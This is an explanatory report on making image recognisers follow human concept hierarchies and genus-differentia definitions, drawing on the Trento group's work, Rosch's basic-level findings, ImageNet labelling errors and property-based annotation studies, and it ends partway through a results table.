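# Aligning machine object recognition with human concept hierarchies and distinguishing features

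## What does it mean to recognise an object by its definition?

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that labels the things in a photograph or video, for example as "guitar". For more than a decade, most recognisers have been neural networks, which learn from large collections of photographs that people have labelled. They are often very accurate, but the way they get from picture to label can be quite unlike the explanation a person would give for the same answer. A person can explain why something is a guitar by using the definition of the word, a stringed instrument with six strings.

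A research group at the University of Trento in Italy, around Fausto Giunchiglia, Luca Erculiani and Andrea Passerini, wants machines to work through the definition in that order. In *Egocentric Hierarchical Visual Semantics*, Erculiani, Bontempelli and colleagues (2023) propose that a system recognise a guitar first as a stringed instrument, and only then by its six strings. They hope such a system could describe what is in front of it in its user's own terms.

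### Genus and differentia

The Trento group traces this kind of definition back to Aristotle. It consists of a genus, which is a more general kind, and a differentia (plural differentiae), which is the feature or features that set the thing apart from others of that kind. Giunchiglia, Erculiani and Passerini (2021) use geometry as an example. A triangle is a plane figure with three straight sides, and a quadrilateral is a plane figure with four. "Plane figure" is the genus of both, and the number of sides is the differentia.

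Each part has two roles in their account. Things with a different genus are different things: a pyramid is not a plane figure, so it cannot be a triangle, and nobody needs to count its sides. The reverse does not hold, since a triangle and a quadrilateral share a genus and still differ. The differentia has to separate them. It separates sibling classes, meaning classes with the same direct parent, and it also separates a child from its parent, because a triangle has a property that plane figures in general lack. In symbols, for two objects a and b:

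a = b if and only if sameGenus(a, b) and not Different(a, b)

The test for Different applies only to pairs that have already passed the test for sameGenus. This is sensible because a differentia is rarely distinctive on its own. For example, having six of some part helps to tell stringed instruments apart but is almost useless for identifying other objects.

Whether two objects count as the same depends on the differentia. A right triangle and an equilateral triangle are the same object when the differentia is the number of sides, and different objects when it is the size of the angles. So any class can serve as the genus for a further split, and Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a hierarchy of any depth as a stack of two-level hierarchies.

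Musical instruments are the group's standing example. Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, worked with nine classes and gave each a differentia that a viewer can look for:

| Class | Genus | Differentia |
|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | (top of the tree) | a mechanism for making sound |
| Stringed instrument | musical instrument | taut strings |
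| Keyboard instrument | musical instrument | a keyboard |
| Wind instrument | musical instrument | a part to blow into |
| Guitar | stringed instrument | six strings |
| Dulcimer | stringed instrument | three or four strings |
| Koto (a Japanese zither) | stringed instrument | thirteen strings |
| Acoustic guitar | guitar | no input jack |
| Electric guitar | guitar | an input jack |

In the table, the differentia at each level is shared by all the classes beneath it. Taut strings distinguish a guitar from a flute, but every class under "stringed instrument" has them, so telling those classes apart requires another feature.

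Each of these entries is only one possible definition of its word. Open English WordNet, an online dictionary database, defines *guitar* more cautiously as "a stringed instrument usually having six strings". A twelve-string guitar fits that definition but fails the Trento test. Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022) point out in *Aligning Visual and Lexical Semantics* that body shape or colour would also divide the stringed instruments, but would produce a tree incompatible with the one above. Some defining properties, such as the type of wood in a koto, do not show in a photograph. Recognising an object "by definition" therefore means recognising it by the visible part of one of several possible definitions.

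How far down the tree an answer should go depends on who is looking. At a concert, in an example from Giunchiglia and colleagues, a member of the audience recognises a stringed instrument, the concertmaster recognises a koto by its thirteen strings, and the player recognises a particular koto bought in early 2021. All of them are right. (Whether people really start from the top is a separate question, since psychologists have found a middle, "basic" level at which people usually name things.)

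A small experiment in the instrument study shows that people can apply a definition without knowing the word it defines. Eight annotators sorted photographs using only the differentiae, such as "with 13 strings", and then named the classes. For the thirteen-string class, only one wrote "koto"; the others wrote "zither", "biwa", "I don't know" or a description. Eight other annotators sorted by the usual class names, and three of them put no pictures under "koto". Sorting by differentia was rough, though, with annotators placing between 16 and 53 pictures in the thirteen-string class, where experts had placed 27. For photographs of a single object, the range was narrower, from 7 to 13, compared with the experts' 12.

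### What an ordinary classifier computes

An ordinary image classifier has a flat list of labels. The network first turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like the coordinates of a point in space. Images that the network treats as similar end up close together. From the embedding it computes one score s per label, and then turns the scores into probabilities. With three labels:

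p(guitar) = exp(s_guitar) / (exp(s_guitar) + exp(s_koto) + exp(s_flute))

Suppose a classifier, given a photograph of a guitar, assigns probabilities of 0.70 to guitar, 0.20 to koto and 0.10 to flute. It outputs "guitar", which is correct, but its output has no entry for "stringed instrument" or "six strings".

Standard training does not force the network to work them out internally either. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, here −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. The penalty is the same whether the remaining 0.30 goes entirely to koto, another stringed instrument, or entirely to flute, a wind instrument. The network may well learn that guitars and kotos are related anyway, because they look somewhat alike, but the objective does not require it.

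Someone who has the tree can add 0.70 and 0.20 and report a 90% probability of a stringed instrument. But the person supplied the tree, and the network might never have detected a string. It may have relied on the background instead. The instrument study mentions a photograph in a standard dataset that is labelled "electric guitar" but that people describe as a stage. A network that responds to stage lighting would label that photograph correctly.

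A hierarchical classifier makes the general decision first. At each node of the tree, it moves to the most probable child. Its answer can differ from a flat classifier's even when both use the same probabilities. Suppose a blurred photograph gets 0.35 for guitar, 0.25 for koto and 0.40 for flute. The flat classifier outputs "flute". The hierarchical classifier first compares 0.60 for stringed instruments with 0.40 for wind instruments and chooses strings. It then chooses "guitar", which has a conditional probability of 0.35/0.60, or about 58%.

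### The common datasets and models

Much of the research on this subject draws on the same few resources, including WordNet, a lexical database of English from Princeton. It groups synonyms into sets, one per meaning, and links each noun to a more general one: sugar maple to maple, maple to tree, tree to plant (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). Most sets also have a gloss, a short dictionary definition. Miller notes that a definition could begin "A sugar maple is a maple that...", but that WordNet does not encode enough relations to finish the sentence. A program can therefore find a noun's genus by following a link, but the differentia is mostly written in ordinary prose.

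ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs, with classes taken from WordNet. Its best-known version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes, and accuracy on it is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They relabelled the ImageNet-1k validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images contained objects from several classes. Accuracy also doesn't take the WordNet tree into account, because it counts only whether the predicted label matches the image's label.

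Researchers at Caltech and the University of California, San Diego built CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Many of the kinds look nearly alike, so telling them apart depends on details such as bill shape or wing colour. Annotators recorded these details for each photograph, which makes the dataset well suited to testing differentiae.

CLIP is a vision-language model that OpenAI published in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text, and training pulls the embedding of each picture towards the embedding of its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP embeds a short text for each candidate label and picks the one whose embedding points in the direction most similar to the photograph's. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it works for labels that nobody chose in advance, but in its standard form CLIP still chooses from a flat list of labels.

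### Three things "alignment" can mean

Aligning recognisers with human concepts can mean three things that are easily confused: using the same categories as people, making decisions in the same order, or deciding for the same reasons.

A musician and a flat classifier with the labels guitar, koto and flute already have the same categories. They may still work through those categories in a different order, because the classifier doesn't identify a stringed instrument before it identifies a guitar. A hierarchical model could follow the human order, from musical instrument to stringed instrument to koto, but output "koto" because the player in the picture is wearing a kimono. A network could also use human reasons without following the human order, by detecting the strings, counting thirteen of them and outputting "koto" in one step. Evidence for one kind of alignment is therefore weak evidence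 for the others, and the Trento proposal needs alignment in categories, order and reasons.

*Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (Diao and Giunchiglia, 2026) compares three ways for human annotators to label images of birds, vehicles and musical instruments. It measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement. In tasks of 50 images, alpha was 0.912 when annotators had only a list of names and 0.937 when the names were arranged in a hierarchy. It rose to 0.974 when each class also had a genus and differentia, so that an annotator checked for a musical instrument, then a string instrument, then a guitar, and finally the features of an acoustic guitar. Adding the definitions helped somewhat more than adding the hierarchy, though the procedure took about 5.5 minutes per task instead of 4.1. These results are modest support for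 the method, because the study used only twelve categories and annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Reasons are the hardest of the three to check, because an explanation can sound right without being true of the model. An explanation is faithful if it names what determined the model's answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. "It has six strings" is a plausible explanation for labelling nearly any picture of a guitar, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the stage lighting. The faithful explanation would then be "There is stage lighting", which few users would accept as a reason to call something a guitar.

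Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, tried to measure the two separately in 13 models, including several versions of CLIP. They averaged the embeddings of each class, repeatedly merged the closest classes to form a tree, and named each merged group after a nearby WordNet entry. One tree grouped bird and deer under "avifaunal", which may reflect the geometry of the embeddings but is zoologically wrong, because deer are not birds.

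They measured faithfulness by dividing the accuracy of walking down the extracted tree by the accuracy of ordinary flat classification. The ratio averaged 94% on a dataset with ten classes and 26% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. They measured plausibility by checking the tree's links against three human-built hierarchies. Models with more faithful trees tended to have less plausible ones, with correlations from about −0.2 to −0.6 depending on the human hierarchy. Both measures are proxies. Two procedures can be equally accurate but fail on different images, and people may not find a tree convincing just because it agrees with a formal hierarchy. Still, a tree that looks sensible may not describe how the model arrives at its answers.

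### What a user gains from a match

If a program answers "stringed instrument, six strings, so a guitar", and these steps faithfully reflect how it reached the answer, users can check them, for example by counting the strings. They can also correct the step that went wrong, whereas with only a label they could only say whether it was right or wrong. In Erculiani and colleagues' system, when a user rejects the proposed genus, the program moves back up the tree until it reaches a genus the user accepts.

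The user can also accept the general part of an answer and doubt the specific part. Human annotators do this when the procedure allows it. In the study by Diao and Giunchiglia, each of three groups left between 46 and 58 of 1,200 images at a broader category because they could not classify them more specifically. Schwalbe and colleagues gave their tree walk a similar option. The walk stops if no child of the current node is similar enough to the image, so an unfamiliar kind of vehicle is labelled "vehicle" rather than guessed to be a motor vehicle or a boat. On the datasets with a hundred or more classes, stopping early left the answer closer to the last correct step of the walk, but did not significantly change its distance from the true class in an independent human hierarchy.

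Walking the tree also lowered accuracy, which averaged 18% on ImageNet, against 67.5% for the flat choice. Those trees came from clustering embeddings, without using human definitions to choose the splits, so the loss may be due more to bad trees than to deciding from the general to the specific.

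## Do people recognise objects this way?

When people have time to look, they mostly don't recognise things from the general to the specific, which makes the Trento proposal harder to defend. People who see a guitar usually call it a guitar, and they confirm that it is a guitar faster than that it is a musical instrument. But when a picture appears for only a few hundredths of a second, people can spot an animal before they can tell that it is a bird.

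### The basic level

The first finding comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her group at Berkeley. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) used nine everyday taxonomies, each with three levels, and called the middle level "basic". In one taxonomy, the top level was musical instrument, the basic level was guitar, piano and drum, and guitar was divided into folk guitar and classical guitar. It had no level for "stringed instrument", the genus in the Trento definition.

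In one experiment, students wrote the names of pictured objects. Of 1,618 answers, 1,595 were at the basic level. The students wrote "guitar" even when their packet contained both a folk guitar and a classical guitar. They probably knew the more general and more specific names for the man-made objects, since other students from the same classes knew nearly all of them.

In another experiment, 45 students each heard a name, saw a colour photograph half a second later, and pressed one of two keys to show whether the name fitted. They took 535 milliseconds on average to confirm a correct basic name, 591 for a general name and 659 for a specific one. Rosch and colleagues speculated that people identify the basic class first, then infer the general class from it (a guitar, so a musical instrument) and look for further attributes to find the specific one. The search for further attributes is close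 to the Trento procedure, except that it starts from "guitar", while the inference from basic to general class runs in the opposite direction.

General names were also little help in finding an object. In a third experiment, a patterned mask partly hid each picture, and students had to say which side of a card it was on. Those who heard a basic name beforehand were right 90% of the time, compared with 81% for those who heard no name and 69% for those who heard a general name. (The last two figures did not differ significantly.)

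Why should the middle level be special? Rosch's explanation uses cue validity, which is the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. The cue validity of a whole category c is the sum over the attributes a that its members share:

V(c) = Σ p(c | a)

Suppose a collection contains two folk guitars, two classical guitars and four drums. All eight make sound. The guitars all have strings, a neck and a waisted body, and only the folk guitars have steel strings. The scores are then:

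- Musical instrument: 1, from making sound.
- Guitar: 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5, because half the things that make sound are guitars, and everything with strings, a neck or a waisted body is a guitar.
- Folk guitar: 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.75, because it shares most of its attributes with classical guitars.

The general category scores low because its members have few attributes in common, and the specific one because few of its attributes are unique to it. The result depends on which attributes are listed, so Rosch's group asked 200 students to write the lists. After seven judges had corrected them, musical instruments had one attribute in common. Guitars, pianos and drums each had 8.3 on average, and their subtypes 8.7. Most of the attributes that students listed for general categories of man-made things were functions, such as "you wear it" for clothing. This is awkward for a recogniser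 that has to start with the most general category. The Trento group's test for a musical instrument, a mechanism for making sound, is also a function, and a camera can see only the parts that perform it.

### Entry points

Recognition does not always start at the basic level. Rosch and colleagues predicted that people would first recognise a very unusual member of a category, such as a beanbag chair, as its own kind. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) found this pattern and introduced the term "entry level" for the level at which people first identify an object. The entry level is "bird" for a sparrow but "penguin" for a penguin, presumably because a penguin looks so little like a typical bird.

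The basic level also depends on the viewer. Rosch's group had expected maple, trout and sparrow to be basic, because anthropologists had found that people who live close to nature name plants and animals at about that level. Their city-dwelling students instead treated tree, fish and bird as basic. One participant, a former aeroplane mechanic, listed far more attributes for aeroplanes than the others did, and pictured them from below, with the engines in view. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later tested experts systematically and found that, within their own field, experts categorised objects as fast at the specific level as at the basic level, and used specific names as often as basic ones.

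A recogniser that copied people would therefore need to start at different points in the hierarchy for different objects and users, instead of always descending from the same root.

### Animal before bird

Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) obtained what looks like the opposite result in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*. They flashed photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds and asked people to lift a finger from a button as quickly as possible if the scene contained a target. In some blocks the target was any animal, and in others it was a bird or a dog. Different participants saw the same bird and dog photographs in the two kinds of block, so the pictures themselves could not explain a difference in the results.

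People responded to animals in 394 milliseconds on average and to birds in 434. In the experiment with dogs, the averages were 386 for animals and 452 for dogs. Accuracy was about the same or slightly better for animals, so people were not just trading accuracy for speed.

The delay depended on what people had to rule out. When they looked for a bird or a dog, half of the non-target pictures showed other animals, and these caused at least 90% of the false alarms. When Macé and colleagues removed the other animals in a second experiment, the delay disappeared. People took 459 milliseconds to respond to dogs when half of the non-target pictures showed other animals, and 478 milliseconds when all of them did.

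| Experiment | Picture visible | General name (ms) | Basic name (ms) | Specific name (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch and colleagues, everyday objects | until the response | 591 | 535 | 659 |
| Macé and colleagues, birds | 26 ms | 394 | 434 | not tested |
| Macé and colleagues, dogs | 26 ms | 386 | 452 | not tested |
| Macé and colleagues, dogs with no other animals to reject | 26 ms | 395 | 391 | not tested |

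Only comparisons within a row mean much, because choosing between two keys takes longer than lifting a finger.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differed in at least two ways. Rosch's students could look for as long as they liked, and they heard a new name before every picture. In the rapid experiments, the picture vanished almost at once and the target stayed the same for a block of 96 trials. In *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, Palmeri and Mack (2015) describe experiments that varied the two factors separately. The basic-level advantage disappeared only when the display was brief and the target category also stayed the same. In *The Dynamics of Categorization*, Mack and Palmeri (2015) found that four general-level trials in a row, within an otherwise random order, were enough to remove the advantage.

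One plausible explanation is that a glance provides only coarse information. This is often enough to tell an animal from a building, and someone who has been looking for animals for several minutes is ready to use it. With more time, the viewer sees finer details, and "dog" becomes easier to check than "animal" because dogs look more alike than animals in general do. Macé's group adds that words may matter. People usually call a dog a "dog", so a task with a new word on every trial may favour the basic level for reasons that have little to do with vision.

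Deciding "animal" faster than "bird" need not mean recognising the genus before the differentia. The visual system could collect evidence for both categories at the same time and need less of it for "animal". Imri Sofer, Sébastien Crouzet and Thomas Serre built a computational model along these lines. Their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Making the Easiest Judgments First When Analyzing Scenes*, attributes the timing differences to how easy the categories are to tell apart.

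The dispute is unresolved. *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies* (2017) cites an eye-movement experiment in which people could pick out the general category at 120 milliseconds, when their accuracy at the basic level was still around chance. That fits a general-first sequence well, but the same result would appear if the general category were simply easier to judge. Most of this evidence also concerns animals, which may be a special case for human vision. None of these experiments tested whether people recognise an object as a stringed instrument before they recognise it as a guitar.

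### Distinctive features

The rapid experiments also say something about differentiae. Looking for dogs delayed people by about 65 milliseconds compared with looking for animals, but looking for birds delayed them by only 40. Macé and colleagues suggest that this is because birds have feathers, wings and beaks, which few other animals have, whereas dogs share their fur and four legs with most mammals. The errors fit this explanation. People mistakenly responded to 38.5% of bears when looking for dogs, but to only 6% when looking for birds. Insects and sea animals caused more trouble in the bird task. (The dog photographs also had more varied backgrounds, which may explain part of the delay.)

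People seem to need distinctive features when similar things are present, and can do without them otherwise. It is less clear that they use shared features first, because research on semantic memory, which is people's general knowledge of what things are, has produced conflicting results. A common method is to show someone the name of a thing and a feature, and measure how long they take to decide whether the feature is true of it. Lorraine Tyler's group at Cambridge argued that the distinctive features of living things should be slow to come to mind, because shared features such as eyes and legs tend to occur together and so reinforce each other, while a tiger's stripes have less support. Randall, Moss, Tyler and colleagues (2004) reported slower responses to the distinctive features of living things. Cree, McNorgan and McRae (2006) found faster responses to distinctive features than to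 shared ones, for both living and non-living things.

If Cree's group is right, the differentia can come to mind before the features of the genus. But these experiments used words, and a person who reads "tiger" already knows what the object is. The results are therefore better evidence about how people retrieve the parts of a definition than about how they recognise objects.

### The twelve-string guitar

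A more basic objection is that many everyday concepts may not have definitions at all. On the classical theory of concepts, a definition gives conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The Trento definition of a guitar fails this test. Six strings are not necessary, because some guitars have twelve, and they are not sufficient, because the viola da gamba, a bowed instrument, usually has six. One could add that players pluck the strings, but the definition would then exclude a guitar played with a violin bow.

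In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that things called by the same word need not share a defining feature. Board games, card games and ball games, for example, resemble one another in various ways, but he could find no single feature that makes them all games. He compared this to a family, in which two siblings may have the same nose and two others the same walk.

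Rosch and Mervis tested this idea in *Family Resemblances* (1975). They asked people to list the attributes of 20 members of each of six general categories. They found almost no attributes common to all 20 members of a category, but many common to the five most typical. Results like these led to prototype theory, according to which people judge membership by similarity to the most typical examples and so consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin.

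Category boundaries are unclear as well. In an experiment reported in *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions. This is a problem for the genus as much as for the differentia. A system that learned one user's hierarchy perfectly might be wrong about bookends a few days later because the user's answer had changed.

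There are two good replies. The first is that a differentia can be typical instead of necessary, as in Open English WordNet's "usually having six strings". People seem to think of definitions in this way already. Rosch and colleagues noticed that the attributes their judges accepted as true of a category were not true of every conceivable member, and concluded that the judges had typical members in mind. A recogniser can treat a typical differentia as evidence:

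odds of guitar after counting = odds before × p(six strings | guitar) / p(six strings | other stringed instrument)

Suppose 95% of guitars have six strings, and 5% of other stringed instruments do. Having six strings then multiplies the odds that an instrument is a guitar by 19. If 3% of guitars and 1% of the others have twelve strings, having twelve multiplies the odds by 3, so a twelve-string guitar is no longer a counterexample to the rule that guitars have six strings. But "six strings, so a guitar" is then only a probable inference, and explanations should present it as one.

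The second reply is that a differentia only has to separate the alternatives under consideration, which psychologists call the contrast set. Six strings identify a guitar if the only alternatives are a koto and a dulcimer, but not if they include a viola da gamba, which can also have six. This reply is consistent with both the Trento group's relative definition of sameness and Macé's finding that dogs take longer to detect among other animals.

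This approach works less well for smart glasses that may be pointed at any object, because nobody can list the alternatives in advance. It can also make almost anything a category of its own. Rosch's group pointed out that one-inch Phillips screwdrivers could be a basic category in a world containing only very short Phillips screwdrivers, but they thought this described a specialised machine better than a human expert. The first of the two replies seems more useful for general-purpose recognition, and the second for a fixed collection such as a museum's.

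### Recognising and explaining

The Trento group does not claim that people recognise things by reciting definitions. Giunchiglia and colleagues concede that verbal definitions work less well during recognition, and ask how often anyone has recognised a person from a description alone. In their example, two things approaching from a distance turn out to be people and then, once the white hair and the moustache are visible, two friends called Karl and Frank. Recognition goes from general to specific in this case because the details become visible late. The same may be true of an object flashed for 26 milliseconds, but it is much less true of a guitar seen in good light from a metre away.

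Children can recognise that two things belong together before they can explain why. When Rosch and colleagues gave three-year-olds sets of three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing, the children were right 99% of the time if the answer was two cats or two cars, but they could name the kind correctly only 65% of the time. Older children could also sort pictures into categories before they could give the category as their reason.

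A genus and a typical differentia are therefore a reasonable way to explain why something counts as a guitar, and people can check them whether or not they used them to recognise it. As a model of how people recognise objects, though, the definition is at most partly right. People often start in the middle of the hierarchy, and they plausibly get from there to a more specific kind by looking for further attributes. The evidence for starting at a more general level comes mainly from brief glimpses and repeated searches for the same target.

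Designers could still make a machine work from the top down if that made its answers more accurate or easier to correct, but they could not justify the choice by human psychology. Some designers start from the basic level instead. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts "dog" and the breed but leaves out "animal", because features such as being alive are hard to see in a picture.

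## Where do a model's classes and a user's words come apart, and what can close the gap?

A recogniser can start at the right level of the hierarchy and still use a word differently from its user. Researchers call this problem the semantic gap. The usual definition comes from *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, 2000), a review of programs that search for pictures by their content. It describes a "lack of coincidence" between the information a program can extract from an image and what the image means to a user "in a given situation". A sharper camera or a larger network can extract more information from the image, but neither provides information about the user or the user's purpose.

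### Why the mapping is many-to-many

The Trento group describes the gap as a many-to-many mapping, because one picture can go with several words and one word with several kinds of picture. *A semantics-driven methodology for high-quality image annotation* (Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao, 2023) gives examples of both from ImageNet. One photograph labelled "guitar" shows only part of the instrument, so "bass" or "ukulele" would fit equally well. The label "dulcimer" covers an American instrument and a Chinese one that look very different.

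Standard classifier training assumes that every picture has exactly one correct label. Suppose a dataset contains 300 equally clear photographs of acoustic guitars, and annotators labeled 100 of them "musical instrument", 100 "guitar" and 100 "acoustic guitar". A network cannot predict which label each photograph was given, so the best it can do is give each label a probability of one third. Its average penalty is then ln 3, or about 1.10, and its answer matches the assigned label for only about a third of similar photographs, even though all three labels are true of all of them.

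In their 2022 instrument study, Giunchiglia and colleagues suggest that people label the same instrument differently because they rely on different distinguishing features (differentiae) without noticing. An ordinary user sees a keyboard and calls the instrument a synthesizer, while a musician notices the control panel and calls it a keyboard workstation. The dataset records both labels but not the features that led to them, so later users cannot tell whether the annotators disagreed about the instrument or just looked at different parts of it.

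### Five kinds of mismatch

Mismatches in the level of detail are the mildest, because the model and the user can both be right. Diao and Giunchiglia found one ImageNet picture filed under "musical instrument", "guitar" and "acoustic guitar". The creators of ImageNet-1k tried to prevent this by choosing 1,000 classes so that none was a more general version of another, but they did not entirely succeed. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 wildlife experts to check the 269 classes of wild animals and their 13,450 validation images. The experts judged that 11.9% of the classes overlapped with another class. For example, ImageNet-1k has separate classes for meerkat and mongoose, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose.

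A word can also have several senses. In Open Images, another large dataset, Diao and Giunchiglia found a live bear, a toy, a cartoon and a person in a costume, all labelled "brown bear". Volkov and colleagues met the same problem when they relabelled ImageNet's validation images and had to decide whether a toy gun was a toy or a gun. They kept the ordinary class label and added a "rendition" mark for toys, drawings and other imitations, so that users of the dataset can decide whether imitations count. All ten models they tested were less accurate on renditions than on single-label images in general, with gaps of 1.3 to 9.8 percentage points.

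Other definitions depend on details that a photograph cannot show, such as the kind of wood in a koto. Volkov's group found a photograph of a sidewinder, an American snake, in the class "Saharan horned viper". The two species evolved separately but look almost identical to non-experts, and the group confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Definitions that rely on the absence of a feature have a similar weakness. An acoustic guitar has no input jack, but the jack on an electric guitar may be out of view, depending on the angle of the photograph.

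Users with different expertise also want different words. In *Aligning Visual and Lexical Semantics*, Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that someone who knows Chinese music may mistake a koto for a zheng, a similar Chinese instrument, while an expert in Japanese music may recognise a particular type of koto, such as a gakuso. Experts don't always agree on words either. One of Luccioni and Rolnick's annotators explained that whether a katydid, a relative of the cricket, counts as a cricket depends on where one draws the boundary, and that people in Britain call it a "bush-cricket".

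Finally, some labels are wrong. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts rejected 12.3% of the wildlife labels, with rates from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. They accepted two of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered species. Almost all the others showed pet ferrets.

Many of these errors also have a semantic cause. "Kit fox" is the name of a species, but a kit is also a young fox of any species, and 92% of the pictures in that class showed young foxes of other species. In the class "leaf beetle", 52% of the pictures were wrong, and most of those showed other beetles sitting on leaves. What counts as an error is not always clear. The Trento group treats a guitar-shaped birthday cake labelled "acoustic guitar" as a mistake, but under Volkov's rules the cake might well be a rendition of a guitar.

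### Labelling by visual properties

ImageNet's labeling procedure made such errors likely. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), ImageNet's creators gave each picture a preliminary label, based partly on its accompanying online text, and then asked crowd workers to confirm that the object was present. The workers saw a definition and a link to Wikipedia, but no alternative labels. A worker shown a ferret and asked whether it is a black-footed ferret has little reason to say no.

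Diao and Giunchiglia's April 2026 paper proposes asking about visible features instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Define the labels. The designers arrange the categories in a hierarchy and give each one a genus and a visible differentia. A goldfinch, for example, is a finch with a crimson face and yellow-and-black wings.
2. Give each meaning its own identifier, such as 2-5-3. Two senses of a word then get different identifiers, and two synonyms share one.
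3. Locate the objects. A detection model finds the objects in a photograph and crops it, so that annotators see one object at a time.
4. Classify each object by its properties. Annotators answer questions about what they can see, and their answers determine the label.

In the last step, the questions move down the tree from the top category. The program first asks whether the object has that category's differentia, and discards the picture if the answer is no. Otherwise it asks about each child category in turn. At the first yes, it moves to that child and asks about the child's own children. If every answer is no, it stops and uses the category it has reached.

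Identifying a koto with the Trento group's tree of instruments might take five questions. The first two are whether it has a mechanism for making sound and whether it has taut strings. The next three are whether it has six strings, three or four, or thirteen. If the picture is too blurred for anyone to count the strings, the label stays at "stringed instrument". Because the program accepts the first yes, the distinguishing features of sibling classes must not overlap, as those of the guitar and the viola da gamba would.

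*Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* (Giunchiglia, Diao and Bagchi, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method that needed less preparation. The program first asks about the category that looks most like the new object, and adds a category when none fits. A recogniser can learn a single user's hierarchy in much the same way. Giunchiglia, Diao and Bagchi also concede that no dataset can suit every purpose, because the right distinguishing features depend on the task.

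The goldfinch is a good test of how much the questions help. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 90% of the pictures in ImageNet's goldfinch class were wrong, and that most of those showed the American goldfinch, a different species without a crimson face. An annotator who had to check the face should have rejected them. But Diao and Giunchiglia's definition appears to come from WordNet, so ImageNet's workers had probably seen it too. If so, showing workers the definition was not enough, and the benefit would have to come from making them answer a question about each part of it.

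### What the agreement scores mean

In Diao and Giunchiglia's test, three people labelled each of 1,200 images in 12 categories. A label stood if at least two of them agreed, and a fourth person stepped in if all three differed.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For unordered categories like these, the observed disagreement, D_o, is the share of pairs of labels for the same image that differ. D_e is the share that would differ if labels were paired at random from the whole collection. An alpha of 0 means people agreed no more often than chance would predict. With 12 equally common categories, random pairs differ 11/12 of the time. If real pairs differ 5% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.05/0.917, or about 0.945.

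The full set of 1,200 images had an alpha of 0.934. The comparison of names, hierarchy and visual properties also covered tasks of 100 images, where agreement was slightly lower throughout:

| What annotators had | Alpha, 50-image tasks | Minutes | Pay | Alpha, 100-image tasks | Minutes | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.912 | 4.12 | £1.00 | 0.896 | 8.27 | £2.00 |
| Names in a hierarchy | 0.937 | 5.08 | £1.50 | 0.914 | 9.22 | £3.00 |
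| Hierarchy and visual properties | 0.974 | 5.47 | £1.50 | 0.958 | 9.47 | £3.00 |

If the categories were about equally common, roughly 8% of pairs disagreed in the 50-image tasks when annotators had only names, and 2.4% when they had visual properties. That is a large reduction for tasks that took only a third longer. Pay may explain a little of it, since annotators with only names earned about 24 pence a minute and those with visual properties about 27. Pay cannot explain why visual properties worked better than the hierarchy alone, because both groups were paid the same per task and the annotators with visual properties took longer.

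The scores were probably so high partly because the pictures were easy. Diao and Giunchiglia screened them and mostly showed one object at a time. On unscreened ImageNet pictures of musical instruments, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023) obtained an alpha of 0.50 for annotators who used names and 0.60 for those who used differentiae. More than half of the pictures in that collection showed several objects. When the annotators who used differentiae labelled single objects instead, their alpha rose to 0.76, and two experts reached 0.99. The group that used names did not repeat the task, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the differentiae.

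The extra time also grows as the hierarchy gets deeper. In a trial with two annotators, labeling by differentiae took 5.6 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for labeling by name. Over a million images, the difference would add up to about 580 hours per pass. The trial's hierarchy had only four levels, and Giunchiglia's group guesses that with eight, differentiae would take a little more than twice as long as names.

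A high alpha also does not mean the labels are correct, because everyone may be following the same bad rule. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts had an average alpha of only 0.72, lower than the crowd workers with names, although they knew far more about their subject. The experts were answering different questions about harder pictures, but the comparison shows that alpha alone is weak evidence of accuracy. A better test of the three conditions would compare each set of labels with experts' labels.

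It is also hard to settle the definitions in advance. Volkov's group used seven trained annotators, who studied the pictures in each class before labelling them and worked through classes with the same WordNet parent together. This is fairly close to the Trento procedure. The group expected it to be sufficient, but new edge cases kept turning up, and they had to revise their definitions and guidelines repeatedly. For a large dataset, the first of Diao and Giunchiglia's four steps may have to continue through the other three.

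### Do the new labels train better networks?

Diao and Giunchiglia also report that eight networks became more accurate when trained on the new kind of label. The networks date from 2012 to 2018, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The first two columns of figures below show these results, and the other three come from the 2022 instrument study. All the numbers are percentages of test images labelled correctly.

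| Network | 2026: original labels | 2026: new labels | 2022: ImageNet labels | 2022: new labels by name | 2022: new labels by differentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
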